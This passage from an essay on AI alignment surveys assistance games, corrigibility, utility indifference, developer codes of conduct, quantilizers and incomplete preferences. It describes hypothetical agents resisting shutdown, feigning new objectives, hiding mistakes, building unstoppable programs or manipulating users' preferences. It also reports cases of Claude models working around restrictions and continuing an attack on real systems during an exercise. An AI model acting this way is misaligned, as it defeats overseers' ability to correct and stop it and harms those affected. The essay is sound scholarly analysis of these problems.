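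The faulty robot meets the disastrous case 5% of the time, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Even if everything else went perfectly, the expected total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. In Carey's example, forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its calculations raises the expected total to 0.9, at least until it can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works.

Carey is right that this is a serious gap. People want an off switch for when every other safeguard has failed, and a mistake in the robot's model is one of the most likely causes of such a failure. The proof that the robot will accept correction assumes that its model contains no such mistake. *Human Control* (2023) later gave four conditions that together guarantee an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and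 that the agent knows what the person has observed. The second may fail when a man has just read one of his mother's letters, because the agent may not know what he read.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers studied assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger one based on Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The human player can see the plan of a house, but the assistant has to infer it from the player's actions, out of more than 10^400 possible plans.

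A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new method separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does.

Real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but the theory had predicted it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, but leave this for future work. The assistant would have to complete a written task that it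 couldn't see, and another language model would judge whether it had succeeded.

Even a careful robot can leave a person without control. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks already stand in a stack. If the person wants an L, she can put the next block on top or at the side. If she wants the other shape, it has to go at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it expects a side block half the time if she wants the L and every time if she doesn't. Suppose it starts by giving the other shape a 20% chance. After she puts a block at the side, the chance rises to

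(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The robot still assigns the L a higher probability and completes it. It would also have completed the L if she had put the block on top. She can't get the shape she wants, even though she has made no mistake and the robot has reasoned correctly from its assumption.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the L, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the other shape. They prove that, in one class of games, this assumption lets a person convey and achieve any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at the start.

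Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, used real machine-learning models to let the robot learn people's preferences from their choices. They proved that if people are fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. A system that works from a single best estimate of them, like the reward models used to train chatbots, doesn't meet this condition.

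Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended the result in a later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They proved that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently on another day. The machine defers less to someone who looks irrational. The man in the flat may be unable to say whether his mother's privacy matters more than his family's memory of her. If he wavers, the robot treats him as a careless judge and has less reason to wait for him, even though he needs more time than usual to decide this question.

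### Whether an end is a fact to discover

Russell's design answers a large part of the objection. Nobody has to specify the objective in advance, and when someone interrupts the machine, it treats the interruption as evidence that its estimate of the objective was wrong. A bus planner that works this way would treat complaints about the Sunday bus as evidence that the town wants something that passengers per hour does not measure.

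But the machine still maximizes, and the only change is that it doesn't fully know the quantity it is maximizing. In an assistance game, what a person wants is literally an unknown in an equation, which is how Horkheimer and Adorno said enlightenment thought treats everything. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* says that our objectives are "in us, and not in them", and that the machine has to optimize preferences people already have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise assume in their 2016 paper that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. They end the paper by calling for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", as if that purpose already existed.

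The man may not have a preference about the letters yet. Suppose his sister tells him that their mother kept them for her grandchildren, so he has no right to throw them out. He can ask whether this is true and, if so, whether it means he must keep them. The robot treats her remark as evidence of what she wants and perhaps of what he will want tomorrow. It can be wrong about either, but it has no way to consider whether she is right.

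Supporters of the design can reasonably reply that θ can stand for anything, including what he would want after hearing good arguments. A robot uncertain about that would have a reason to tell him what his sister said before it touched the box. This is an improvement, and it fits the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. But someone still has to say which arguments are good. A robot that only predicts which arguments would persuade him would give a clever fallacy as much weight as a sound argument.

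### Preferences that change under the machine's influence

The original game doesn't allow for a change of mind. Suppose the man tells the robot to throw out the box, talks to his sister that evening, and tells it in the morning to keep the box. If the robot assumes that his preference is fixed and that he answers correctly 90% of the time, the two instructions cancel out and it returns to its original 60%. The model gives both instructions the same weight, even though he thought much harder before giving the second.

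A designer can let preferences change over time, but then she has to decide whether to count the man's wishes from before or after the change. If the robot judges the result by what he wants afterwards, it can gain by changing him. A few remarks about clutter might make him glad to lose the letters, and throwing them out would then be worth 10 for certain, whereas asking him is worth 6 even if he never errs. If the robot judges by what he wanted at the start, it has no reason to manipulate him, but it will also hold him to a wish he has given up for good reasons.

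In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a social media algorithm designed to maximize clicks can make users more predictable instead of finding things they like. He suggests that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In a passage quoted by Ashton and Franklin (2022), he writes that the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to increase its own reward. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't establish what any platform has done. An algorithm that chooses each item only to get the next click has no incentive to change the user, though one trained to maximize clicks over months might.

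He answers that machines should learn which processes of preference change people accept. He puts it in terms of processes because someone who wants to want less cake already prefers to eat less of it but lacks the ability to act on that preference. His examples of acceptable processes are travelling, joining a community that discusses many moral traditions, and spending time alone to think. He calls these processes preference-neutral because people don't expect them to push their preferences in a particular direction. He compares going through one to running an experiment, where you can't predict the result but expect to be better off for knowing it.

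This brings Russell closer to Habermas than his three principles suggest, because a free exchange of reasons would be an obvious example of such a process. But in Russell's framework, people's views about which processes are acceptable are just more preferences for the machine to learn, and the machine could influence those too. *New circumstances, new values?* argues that an AI system may be able to rewrite someone's goals in a ten-minute conversation. Most people consider a short conversation harmless and brainwashing wrong, so their existing preferences give no guidance about a short conversation that brainwashes someone. The essay concludes that relying on stated preferences, or preferences about preferences, will not be enough. Nobody knows how easy it is to change someone that completely, but the argument also applies to slower influence that people don't notice.

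Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the idea that people's preferences already exist and only need to be measured. They cite experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it, but not when told how many die, although the odds are identical. They also cite evidence that making a choice can change how much people value the options, especially when they were unsure beforehand. They conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, free from manipulation and acceptable to people on reflection.

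Kanwal and Tran describe people more accurately than the 2016 game does, but their remedy invites a new version of the objection. They call alignment a control problem and treat a person's values as variables that the system's actions help to change. This is a very clear case of what Horkheimer and Adorno criticized, the use of reason to manage people as things. The requirement that people endorse the changes on reflection works against this, provided that someone asks them and accepts a refusal.

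### Which complaints the design escapes

Of the four complaints about turning ends into means, Russell's design best answers the one about displaced ends, where the machine improves a measurement instead of the thing that mattered. A chatbot trained on approval is rewarded whenever a user approves, even if it misled her. An assistance-game robot gains nothing by tricking the man into leaving the switch alone, because its reward depends on whether he wants the letters. This holds only if the robot's model can represent what he wants. In Carey's example, the wrong sign displaces the end completely. Reward hacking could also return if a language model judges the results, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose for chatbots.

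The design only partly answers the complaint about fixed ends. No particular end is fixed, and people can correct the machine's estimate of their preferences by acting differently. But the machine's objective is always to satisfy preferences, and it can't judge whether a preference deserves to be satisfied. If it served a persecuting government, learning that government's preferences would only make it more effective at persecution.

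Making a machine uncertain about human preferences does not answer the complaint that it treats values as exchangeable. In the stationery example, the machine measures staples and paperclips on one scale, and it would measure honesty and kindness the same way. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports an exchange in which the magazine argued that alignment must respect incommensurable cultures, and Russell replied that a machine adding up everyone's utility would do so automatically. He said that an action affecting only Chinese people would reflect their values, and one affecting only Americans would reflect theirs. That is a good answer to the fear of one uniform set of values. But when an action affects both groups, adding up utilities assumes that there is a rate at which one group's gain offsets the other's loss.

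The design also doesn't change values that a developer installs because they are useful to the developer. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a designer who uses market research to program the robot for unknown customers. The man in the flat can stop the robot from throwing out a box, but the switch gives him no say over the designer's list of things he might want.

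## Corrigibility and deference to humans

A machine that is uncertain what people want lets them switch it off because it expects to learn something from their decision. If it becomes confident enough, or its model of people is wrong, it no longer has that reason to defer. Researchers working on corrigibility try to design machines that would accept correction even in those cases.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the term its technical meaning. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it repairs the button or at least tells someone. It builds other systems only if they are also corrigible.

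### Why a maximizer resists correction

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal, which explains why an ordinary maximizer isn't corrigible. Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and the agent's objective is to maximize the amount collected. The association decides this is too harsh and wants to change the objective to keeping tenants in their homes. The agent may understand that this is what the programmers meant all along. But it would collect less rent after the change, so it has a reason to prevent the change, or to pretend to have the new objective until nobody can correct it.

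Soares and colleagues consider two obvious remedies and reject both. One is to make the agent uncertain about its objective. They imagine an agent that is supposed to maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to find out which, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Carey later showed the same problem in a worked example of a robot with the wrong sign in its program.

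The other remedy is to penalize deception. But the agent then has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that its definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, however good the restraints, and they want one that never has an incentive to resist.

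### Compensating the machine for being shut down

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues reduce it to a single button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The task is to combine them so that the agent

- shuts down when someone presses the button,
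- has no incentive to prevent the press,
- has no incentive to cause it,
- builds other systems only if they obey the button as well, and
- otherwise does its normal work.

Suppose a month of normal work is worth 10 points to the rent agent. It has made a mistake in its letters, and there is a 50% chance that a manager will notice and press the button. At a cost of 1 point, the agent can hide the mistake, which reduces the chance to 10%. Or, also for 1 point, it can send such alarming letters that the chance rises to 90%. Its choice depends on what shutdown is worth:

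| Value of being shut down | Leave things alone | Hide the mistake | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 points | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Whatever normal work would have brought | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent hides its mistake if shutdown is worth too little, and frightens tenants to get itself switched off if shutdown is worth too much. Setting the value at exactly 10 would work here, but only until the agent's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is indifferent to being shut down until it wins the lottery, which gives it a lot to lose.

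The last row uses a technique called utility indifference, developed by one of the paper's co-authors, Stuart Armstrong. It recalculates the compensation for each action the agent might take:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if someone does

f = (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S with a press)

The first part of f adds the value of the work the agent will miss, and the second part subtracts whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. If the agent leaves things alone and shutting down is worth 3, f is 10 − 3 = 7, so it expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. If it hides the mistake, it expects 9 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any points just to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because f is then a constant and only U_S can affect its choice.

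The construction still fails. Suppose the agent writes a program to send its letters, and making the program stop when the agent stops would take extra work worth 0.1 points. If the program can't be stopped, letters will keep going out after a shutdown, and U_S will be −100 instead of 3. The agent should obviously do the extra work. But the compensation grows to cover the damage:

Program that stops: 3 + (9.9 − 3) = 9.9

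Program that doesn't: −100 + (10 + 100) = 10

The agent prefers the unstoppable program. It would make the same choice however small the saving and however bad the damage.

The agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to arrange its own shutdown. In an example from the paper, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. Alternatively, the agent can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 points. The arm is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button could instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people will shut it down.

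Soares and colleagues suspect that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases could fix the coin problem. They think the problem with the unstoppable program is harder, because compensation for lost utility is central to the technique. They also point out that someone has to define shutting down. If an agent is constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could kill people, but taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. They conclude that a solution may have to abandon utility maximization. Later work on agents with incomplete preferences pursues this option.

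In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) added a safety layer to a utility maximizer. He proved that, in a large class of simulated worlds he calls non-hostile, the agent lets authorized parties change its goals and has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. In a hostile world, other forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

### Corrigibility as a disposition

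Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, described a broader form of correction than a button in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants a machine that helps him find out whether he built the right machine, keeps him informed, helps him clarify what he wants and leaves him in effective control of his resources. He expects these behaviors to emerge in a machine that tries to do what its user would want, because users want to stay in control.

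Christiano also argues that the machine doesn't have to get this exactly right. An assistant that misjudges how a manager likes her letters worded can still work out that she doesn't want to be deceived. It will then help her find its remaining mistakes, and each correction makes the next one easier. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from almost anywhere.

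Nobody has shown how far an AI assistant can start from full corrigibility and still be corrected toward it. A property manager will notice badly worded letters and have her assistant fix them, but if the assistant has a slightly wrong idea of what it means to keep her informed, she may never hear about the mistake. Christiano's assistant also defers because its user wants to be in charge, so a manager who would rather not think about evictions could end up with an assistant that quietly decides them for her.

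*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) builds on work by the AI researcher Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility the only goal of training. Other values can give a system a reason to resist correction, so Harms would leave them out. The paper suggests that developers could write a mathematical measure of corrigibility and reward agents for it in simulations with artificial supervisors. They could also ask human raters to judge how much an answer empowers people and defers to them, or write a constitution entirely about corrigibility and hire testers to attack the trained system.

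A known weakness of training a system to score well on a measure of deference is that it may only learn to look deferential to the graders. Yet people rely on corrigibility to discover this kind of mistake.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the task but ranks it last. His agent has separate scores for deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, in that order of priority. The weights are so far apart that lower-priority scores can't outweigh a higher-priority one. If each score is either 0 or 1 and the weights are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, failing to defer loses 10,000 points, while perfect results on everything else earn 1,111.

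Nayebi contrasts his design with training on human comparisons, which merges all norms into one learned score. His design therefore answers the complaint that values are treated as exchangeable better than most, at least for the values he ranks above the task. He proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game where each side sees only part of the situation. For an agent that learns its scores imperfectly, acts over many steps and creates copies of itself, he proves only an upper limit on the probability that it will violate a safety property.

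He also proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general method can determine whether the rewritten agent will ever violate corrigibility. Suppose the attacker makes the agent run some program and resist shutdown only if the program finishes. Predicting the agent's behaviour would then require knowing whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this for every program. An inspector can still certify that the agent will remain corrigible for a fixed number of steps.

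### What developers ask of their models

Developers of commercial models have to decide how much deference to ask for before a complete theory exists. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) places its Claude models between two extremes. One is a model that cares only about conforming to an outside source, such as a company or a document. It would refuse to help build a biological weapon because the rules forbid it, without caring about the people the weapon would kill. Anthropic worries that if such a model stopped conforming, it would have no other values to restrain it. The other is a model that acts on its own judgment and could impose its mistakes on everyone.

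The constitution asks Claude to have good values of its own but, during the present period of AI development, to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude doesn't have to agree with Anthropic about what is true or good. It may argue, propose alternatives or, like a conscientious objector, decline to take part in something it finds seriously wrong. It must not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic explains its reasons at length but wants this priority to hold even if Claude finds them unconvincing. Anthropic admits that Claude could therefore end up accepting correction when resisting would have been right.

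Microsoft's approach emphasizes control more. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft that Microsoft published in September to guide its models from 2027. The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft to growing industry-wide concern about control.

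Current models don't reliably behave this way. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In an earlier assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic took a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during an exercise and edited it to make clearer that this was not a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but continued the attack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In some of the incidents the models did try to stop, but they never abandoned the exercises they had been set. This failure of correction came from following instructions too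 single-mindedly rather than from rebellion. A model can therefore be obedient about a task and still be hard to stop, and training it to be obedient may make it harder to stop.

### The perfect instrument

Suppose the research succeeds and the housing association gets a completely deferential agent. It collects rent or protects tenants, depending on what the director wants. All its ends come from outside, which is what Horkheimer means by surrender to heteronomous contents. In *Eclipse of Reason* he writes, "Having given up autonomy, reason has become an instrument," and complains that on the modern view thought serves any endeavour, "good or bad". To a critic, alignment researchers seem to have responded to their original worry, a machine that relentlessly pursues a bad end, by building one that will pursue whatever end anyone gives it.

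Harms's proposal is the most open to this criticism because it deliberately leaves out any value that could compete with deference. Anthropic makes a related criticism when it rejects the idea of building a model that cares only about conforming.

But taking ends from outside is a fault only in something that could have governed itself. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts to AI. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it for that and people use it that way. Fourie argues that AI systems are artefacts, since people impose their ends through design, training and use. On this view, the rent agent doesn't lose autonomy by obeying, because it never had any.

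Fourie assumes, but does not try to prove, that AI systems are artefacts of this kind. Unlike a bed, an AI system might be able to follow an argument about its ends. If so, it might be capable of something like self-government, and complete deference would then take something away from it. Horkheimer, however, was concerned with what happens when people and their institutions stop reasoning about ends.

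It therefore makes more sense to ask whether people and machine together keep ends open to reason. There is a strong case that corrigibility does this, because a corrigible agent leaves ends to people, who can at least be argued with, and acts on what they decide. If tenants persuade the association that it should never evict a family in winter, a corrigible agent will stop those evictions. An agent that protects its objective will continue them, however good the tenants' argument is. An incorrigible agent with excellent values might treat tenants better than the association does, but if they later found a mistake in its idea of fairness, they couldn't correct it.

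### Who gives the orders

This answer works only if the people who give the orders reason about ends and have to answer to those affected. The definition of corrigibility requires neither. Soares and colleagues define correction by what the system's creators regard as corrective, and Holtman refers to authorized parties. The association's tenants are neither creators nor authorized parties. They can write to the director, but if he ignores them, the agent's perfect obedience to him does not help them.

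*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an AI system's goals accept updates. Its impact statement concedes that someone could use corrigibility to turn a system away from a goal that benefits society and toward one that serves "limited private interests". The paper therefore recommends care over who may update a system and which updates they may make, and it mentions voluntary commitments, regulation and oversight bodies as possible safeguards.

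A perfectly obedient machine can also weaken an existing safeguard, which is that people who want to do wrong often need others to help. A director who wants to do something shameful normally needs clerks to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, stall or tell a newspaper. Anthropic argues in its constitution that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that replacing them with AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to be able to refuse. Horkheimer argued that democracy has no guarantee against tyranny once it rests only on people's interests. The need for many people's cooperation was never a guarantee either, but it made tyranny harder, even where nobody could prove to the tyrant that he was wrong.

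Obedient machines might also make the people who command them worse at judging ends. In *Beyond Technocratic Control* (in Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues' *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI*, 2025), Michael Färber and Birte Platow argue that alignment should aim to develop human maturity and responsibility as well as to control machines. Their idea of maturity comes partly from Kant's account of enlightenment. They write about education, and think a system that treats learners as inputs and outputs teaches passivity as a "hidden curriculum", whatever its official subject. They offer a theory of education and no measurements, so the effect on managers is a guess. It is plausible, though, because a manager whose machines carry out every instruction in seconds has to explain himself less often than one who has to persuade his staff.

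### An order to stop and an unjust order

The alternative is a system that refuses orders it judges to be wrong. It is less of an instrument because it evaluates what people ask of it, which Horkheimer says modern reason no longer does. It is also harder to correct, because its judgment may be the thing that needs correcting, though how serious this is depends on the order.

Suppose an officer tells the rent agent to stop sending letters because she thinks it has misread a rule. The agent is confident that it hasn't. The letters contain instructions for applying to a hardship fund, and 40 families will miss the deadline if the letters go out late. An agent that refuses to stop when it judges stopping to be wrong will help those families if it is right. But if it has misread the rule, it will be just as confident and will refuse when the officer most needs to stop it. The officer therefore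 can't tell whether the agent is right by asking how sure it is.

So the agent should tell her about the deadline and then stop. If she was wrong, she can restart it, or the association can extend the deadline. Some families may lose money that nobody repays. But people can usually still reconsider after the agent stops, which they can't do if it refuses. The exceptions are cases like the half-finished building, where stopping suddenly does damage that nobody can undo. Designers can deal with many of these by deciding beforehand how to stop safely, which is better than leaving that decision to the agent when it has a reason to continue.

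Suppose the director tells the agent to move repair requests from members of the tenants' union to the bottom of the list. A purely deferential agent obeys at once. Twelve clerks might once have had to know about this, but now only the director does. An agent with values of its own can refuse and tell him so. People still make the decision, since the director can try to justify the order, find another way to carry it out or reconsider, but he may have to involve someone who will object.

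An agent can always stop when told to and still sometimes refuse to act, because refusing gives it much less power over people than continuing against their orders. Anthropic asks roughly this of Claude. It also wants Claude's refusals to go no further than not taking part, because a system that many people depend on could threaten to refuse in order to get its way on other matters.

Refusals can be mistaken too. The director may have put off those repairs because most of the union's members live in one block, where a contractor has to remove asbestos before anyone can work safely. The agent sees only that the list matches the union's membership. If it refuses and won't listen to his explanation, it becomes an obstacle nobody can argue with. A right to refuse therefore has to come with a duty to consider reasons, though a director who lies about the asbestos may still deceive the agent.

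Training a system to refuse may also affect how it takes correction in general. *It’s a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a largely favourable review of Anthropic's constitution, raises the concern that a model which feels obliged to refuse some corrections will develop a generally less obedient character. This concern is based on experiments in which what a model learned in one situation changed its behaviour in others. The reviewer expects the constitution to make misuse less common, but also to make it slightly more likely that AI systems will stop doing what people need. The reviewer thinks the size of the benefit depends on how Claude handles a conflict between resisting a clearly unethical correction and not undermining oversight.

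That conflict is the hardest case because it combines the order to stop with the unjust order. Suppose the director responds to the agent's refusal by having it retrained to stop objecting. If the agent accepts, its refusal protects the tenants only as long as the director allows. If it resists, it is defending its own values against correction, and nobody outside can tell whether those values are good or faulty. Anthropic chooses acceptance. Under its constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, without fighting retraining or shutdown, even if Anthropic itself were guilty of extreme misconduct.

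This is probably the right choice while nobody can reliably check a model's values, but it shifts the problem to developers and their customers. A housing association that rents its agent from a developer usually can't retrain it, so the developer decides which orders it refuses. The association's director can still look for a more obedient agent from another supplier. Even Anthropic's constitution covers only its main general-use models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

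The tenants therefore need some power that doesn't depend on the agent's character. For example, they could have a right to see the instructions that set the order of repairs, and to appeal to a tribunal that can make the association change them. A corrigible agent would then carry out the tribunal's decision as readily as it carried out the director's.

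## Agents that do not maximize

Soares and colleagues suspected that a corrigible agent might have to give up utility maximization. Searching hard for the highest score also exposes the flaws in a reward model. A designer might therefore hope to answer several complaints at once by building an agent that stops short of the maximum or has no single quantity to maximize.

### Good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon described people as satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough. A homeowner satisfices by taking the first offer above £300,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines a satisficing machine as one that takes the first action whose value passes a threshold.

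Such a machine has no reason to search for extreme plans, but nothing stops it from adopting one. If a trading program has to make £10,000 by this evening, a plan that crashes the market may be good enough. Whether the program does this depends on which plan it considers first.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits how far a machine can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

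Imagine 1,000 trading plans that human traders use equally often. One of them would crash the market, but it also has the highest expected profit. A maximizer picks that plan every time. A quantilizer set to 10% ranks the plans by profit, keeps the best 100 and picks one of them at random, so it chooses the disastrous plan one time in a hundred. That is ten times as often as human traders choose it, and it can't be more than ten times, wherever the plan comes in the ranking. In general, if people take an action with probability P and the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, then

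probability that the quantilizer takes the action ≤ P / q

Expected damage can also rise at most tenfold, as long as no plan's damage is counted as negative. The designer doesn't need to know which plan is disastrous. In this example, the quantilizer also earns only slightly less than the maximizer. If expected profits are spread evenly from £1 to £1,000, human traders average about £500, the quantilizer about £950 and the maximizer £1,000.

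*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may be choosing among only bad apples.

The guarantee protects much less when the harm is common. If 80 of the 1,000 plans cheat customers, and cheating is profitable, all 80 may be among the best 100. The quantilizer would then cheat 80% of the time, compared with 8% for human traders, which is exactly the tenfold increase the guarantee allows. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a machine with a 1% risk of causing a crash each day has a 63% chance of causing one within 100 days.

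Keeping more of the plans reduces these risks, but a quantilizer that keeps all of them only imitates ordinary traders. According to Google DeepMind's paper, both satisficers and quantilizers are likely to lose too much performance to be worthwhile, because they limit the machine even where a harder search would do no harm. Choosing at random does not remove the tendency to seek power either. Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), cover quantilizers as well as maximizers.

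### Two careers and a raise

A quantilizer still ranks every plan on a single scale before it picks one. Some philosophers deny that such a scale always exists. They use the small-improvement argument to defend the view that two values can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not exactly equal.

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a choice between becoming a clarinettist and becoming a lawyer. A student who has thought hard about it may prefer neither. When the law firm offers another £500 a year, she prefers the higher-paid law job to the original one, but still doesn't prefer it to the clarinet. The two careers therefore weren't equal for her, because if they had been, any improvement to one would have made her prefer it.

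One utility number for each option can't represent this. If having no preference means having equal utility, her attitudes require

u(law) = u(clarinet)

u(law with raise) = u(clarinet)

u(law with raise) > u(law)

The first two lines imply that law is worth the same with or without the raise, which contradicts the third. Two numbers for each option can represent her preferences. Suppose law scores 7 for money and 2 for music, law with the raise scores 8 and 2, and the clarinet scores 3 and 9. She prefers one option to another exactly when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The raise then makes law better without making it better than the clarinet.

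Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, because the student neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. The theorem that turns a ranking into utilities assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent.

Her preference may instead be indeterminate, or she may have one and not know it yet. The second explanation is plausible for someone who has never worked in a law firm, but less so for someone who has spent years in both professions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. Their own example is a person choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers security but no political freedom.

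They also explain that an AI system with complete preferences may steer people toward certain careers because its designers programmed it to regard those careers as best, even when the people themselves have not formed a preference. For example, a careers program that scores law at 70.1 and music at 70.0 could steer thousands of undecided students to law school because of a difference of 0.1.

### The money pump

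The standard argument against incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent who has them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with the simpler case of cyclic preferences. A professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, and after three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

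The student can lose money too, even though her preferences are not circular. Suppose she has the law firm's offer with the raise. Someone offers to exchange it for a place in an orchestra, and since she prefers neither, she may accept. Then someone offers to exchange the orchestra place for the law job without the raise, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she has given up £500 a year.

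She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up law with the raise, she won't take law without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Sami Petersen has worked out such a rule, which makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps.

Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. He holds that a choice should depend only on what a person can still get, and the student's second choice is between the orchestra and the ordinary law job however she arrived at it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that an engineer doesn't have to settle this, because a machine can make a plan and stick to it even if doing so is irrational. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that money-pump arguments rest on assumptions that may be false, so they aren't theorems about how advanced machines must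 behave.

The engineering reply is convincing if the machine keeps track of what it has given up. There is also a good case that the student is rational, which is a separate question. Whichever career she picks, she does not prefer the other one. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without contradiction. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact conditions under which arguments like the one about the raise reveal incompleteness, and concludes that these arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

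### No preference about when to stop

Thornley bases a safety proposal on the small-improvement argument. The compensation that Soares and colleagues studied had to match the value of the lost work exactly, because an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between a short life and a long one will prefer the long one as soon as it gets slightly better. Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between lifetimes of the same length but none between lifetimes of different lengths, however much one of them improves. This goes further than the student's incompleteness, since a large enough raise would presumably make her prefer law.

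Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. He argues that this randomness wouldn't make an agent resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed lifetimes. It can only change the odds of each, and it won't give anything up to do that. He compares it to a customer whose free ice cream flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

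Thornley's worked example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter life | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 0 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Longer life | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |
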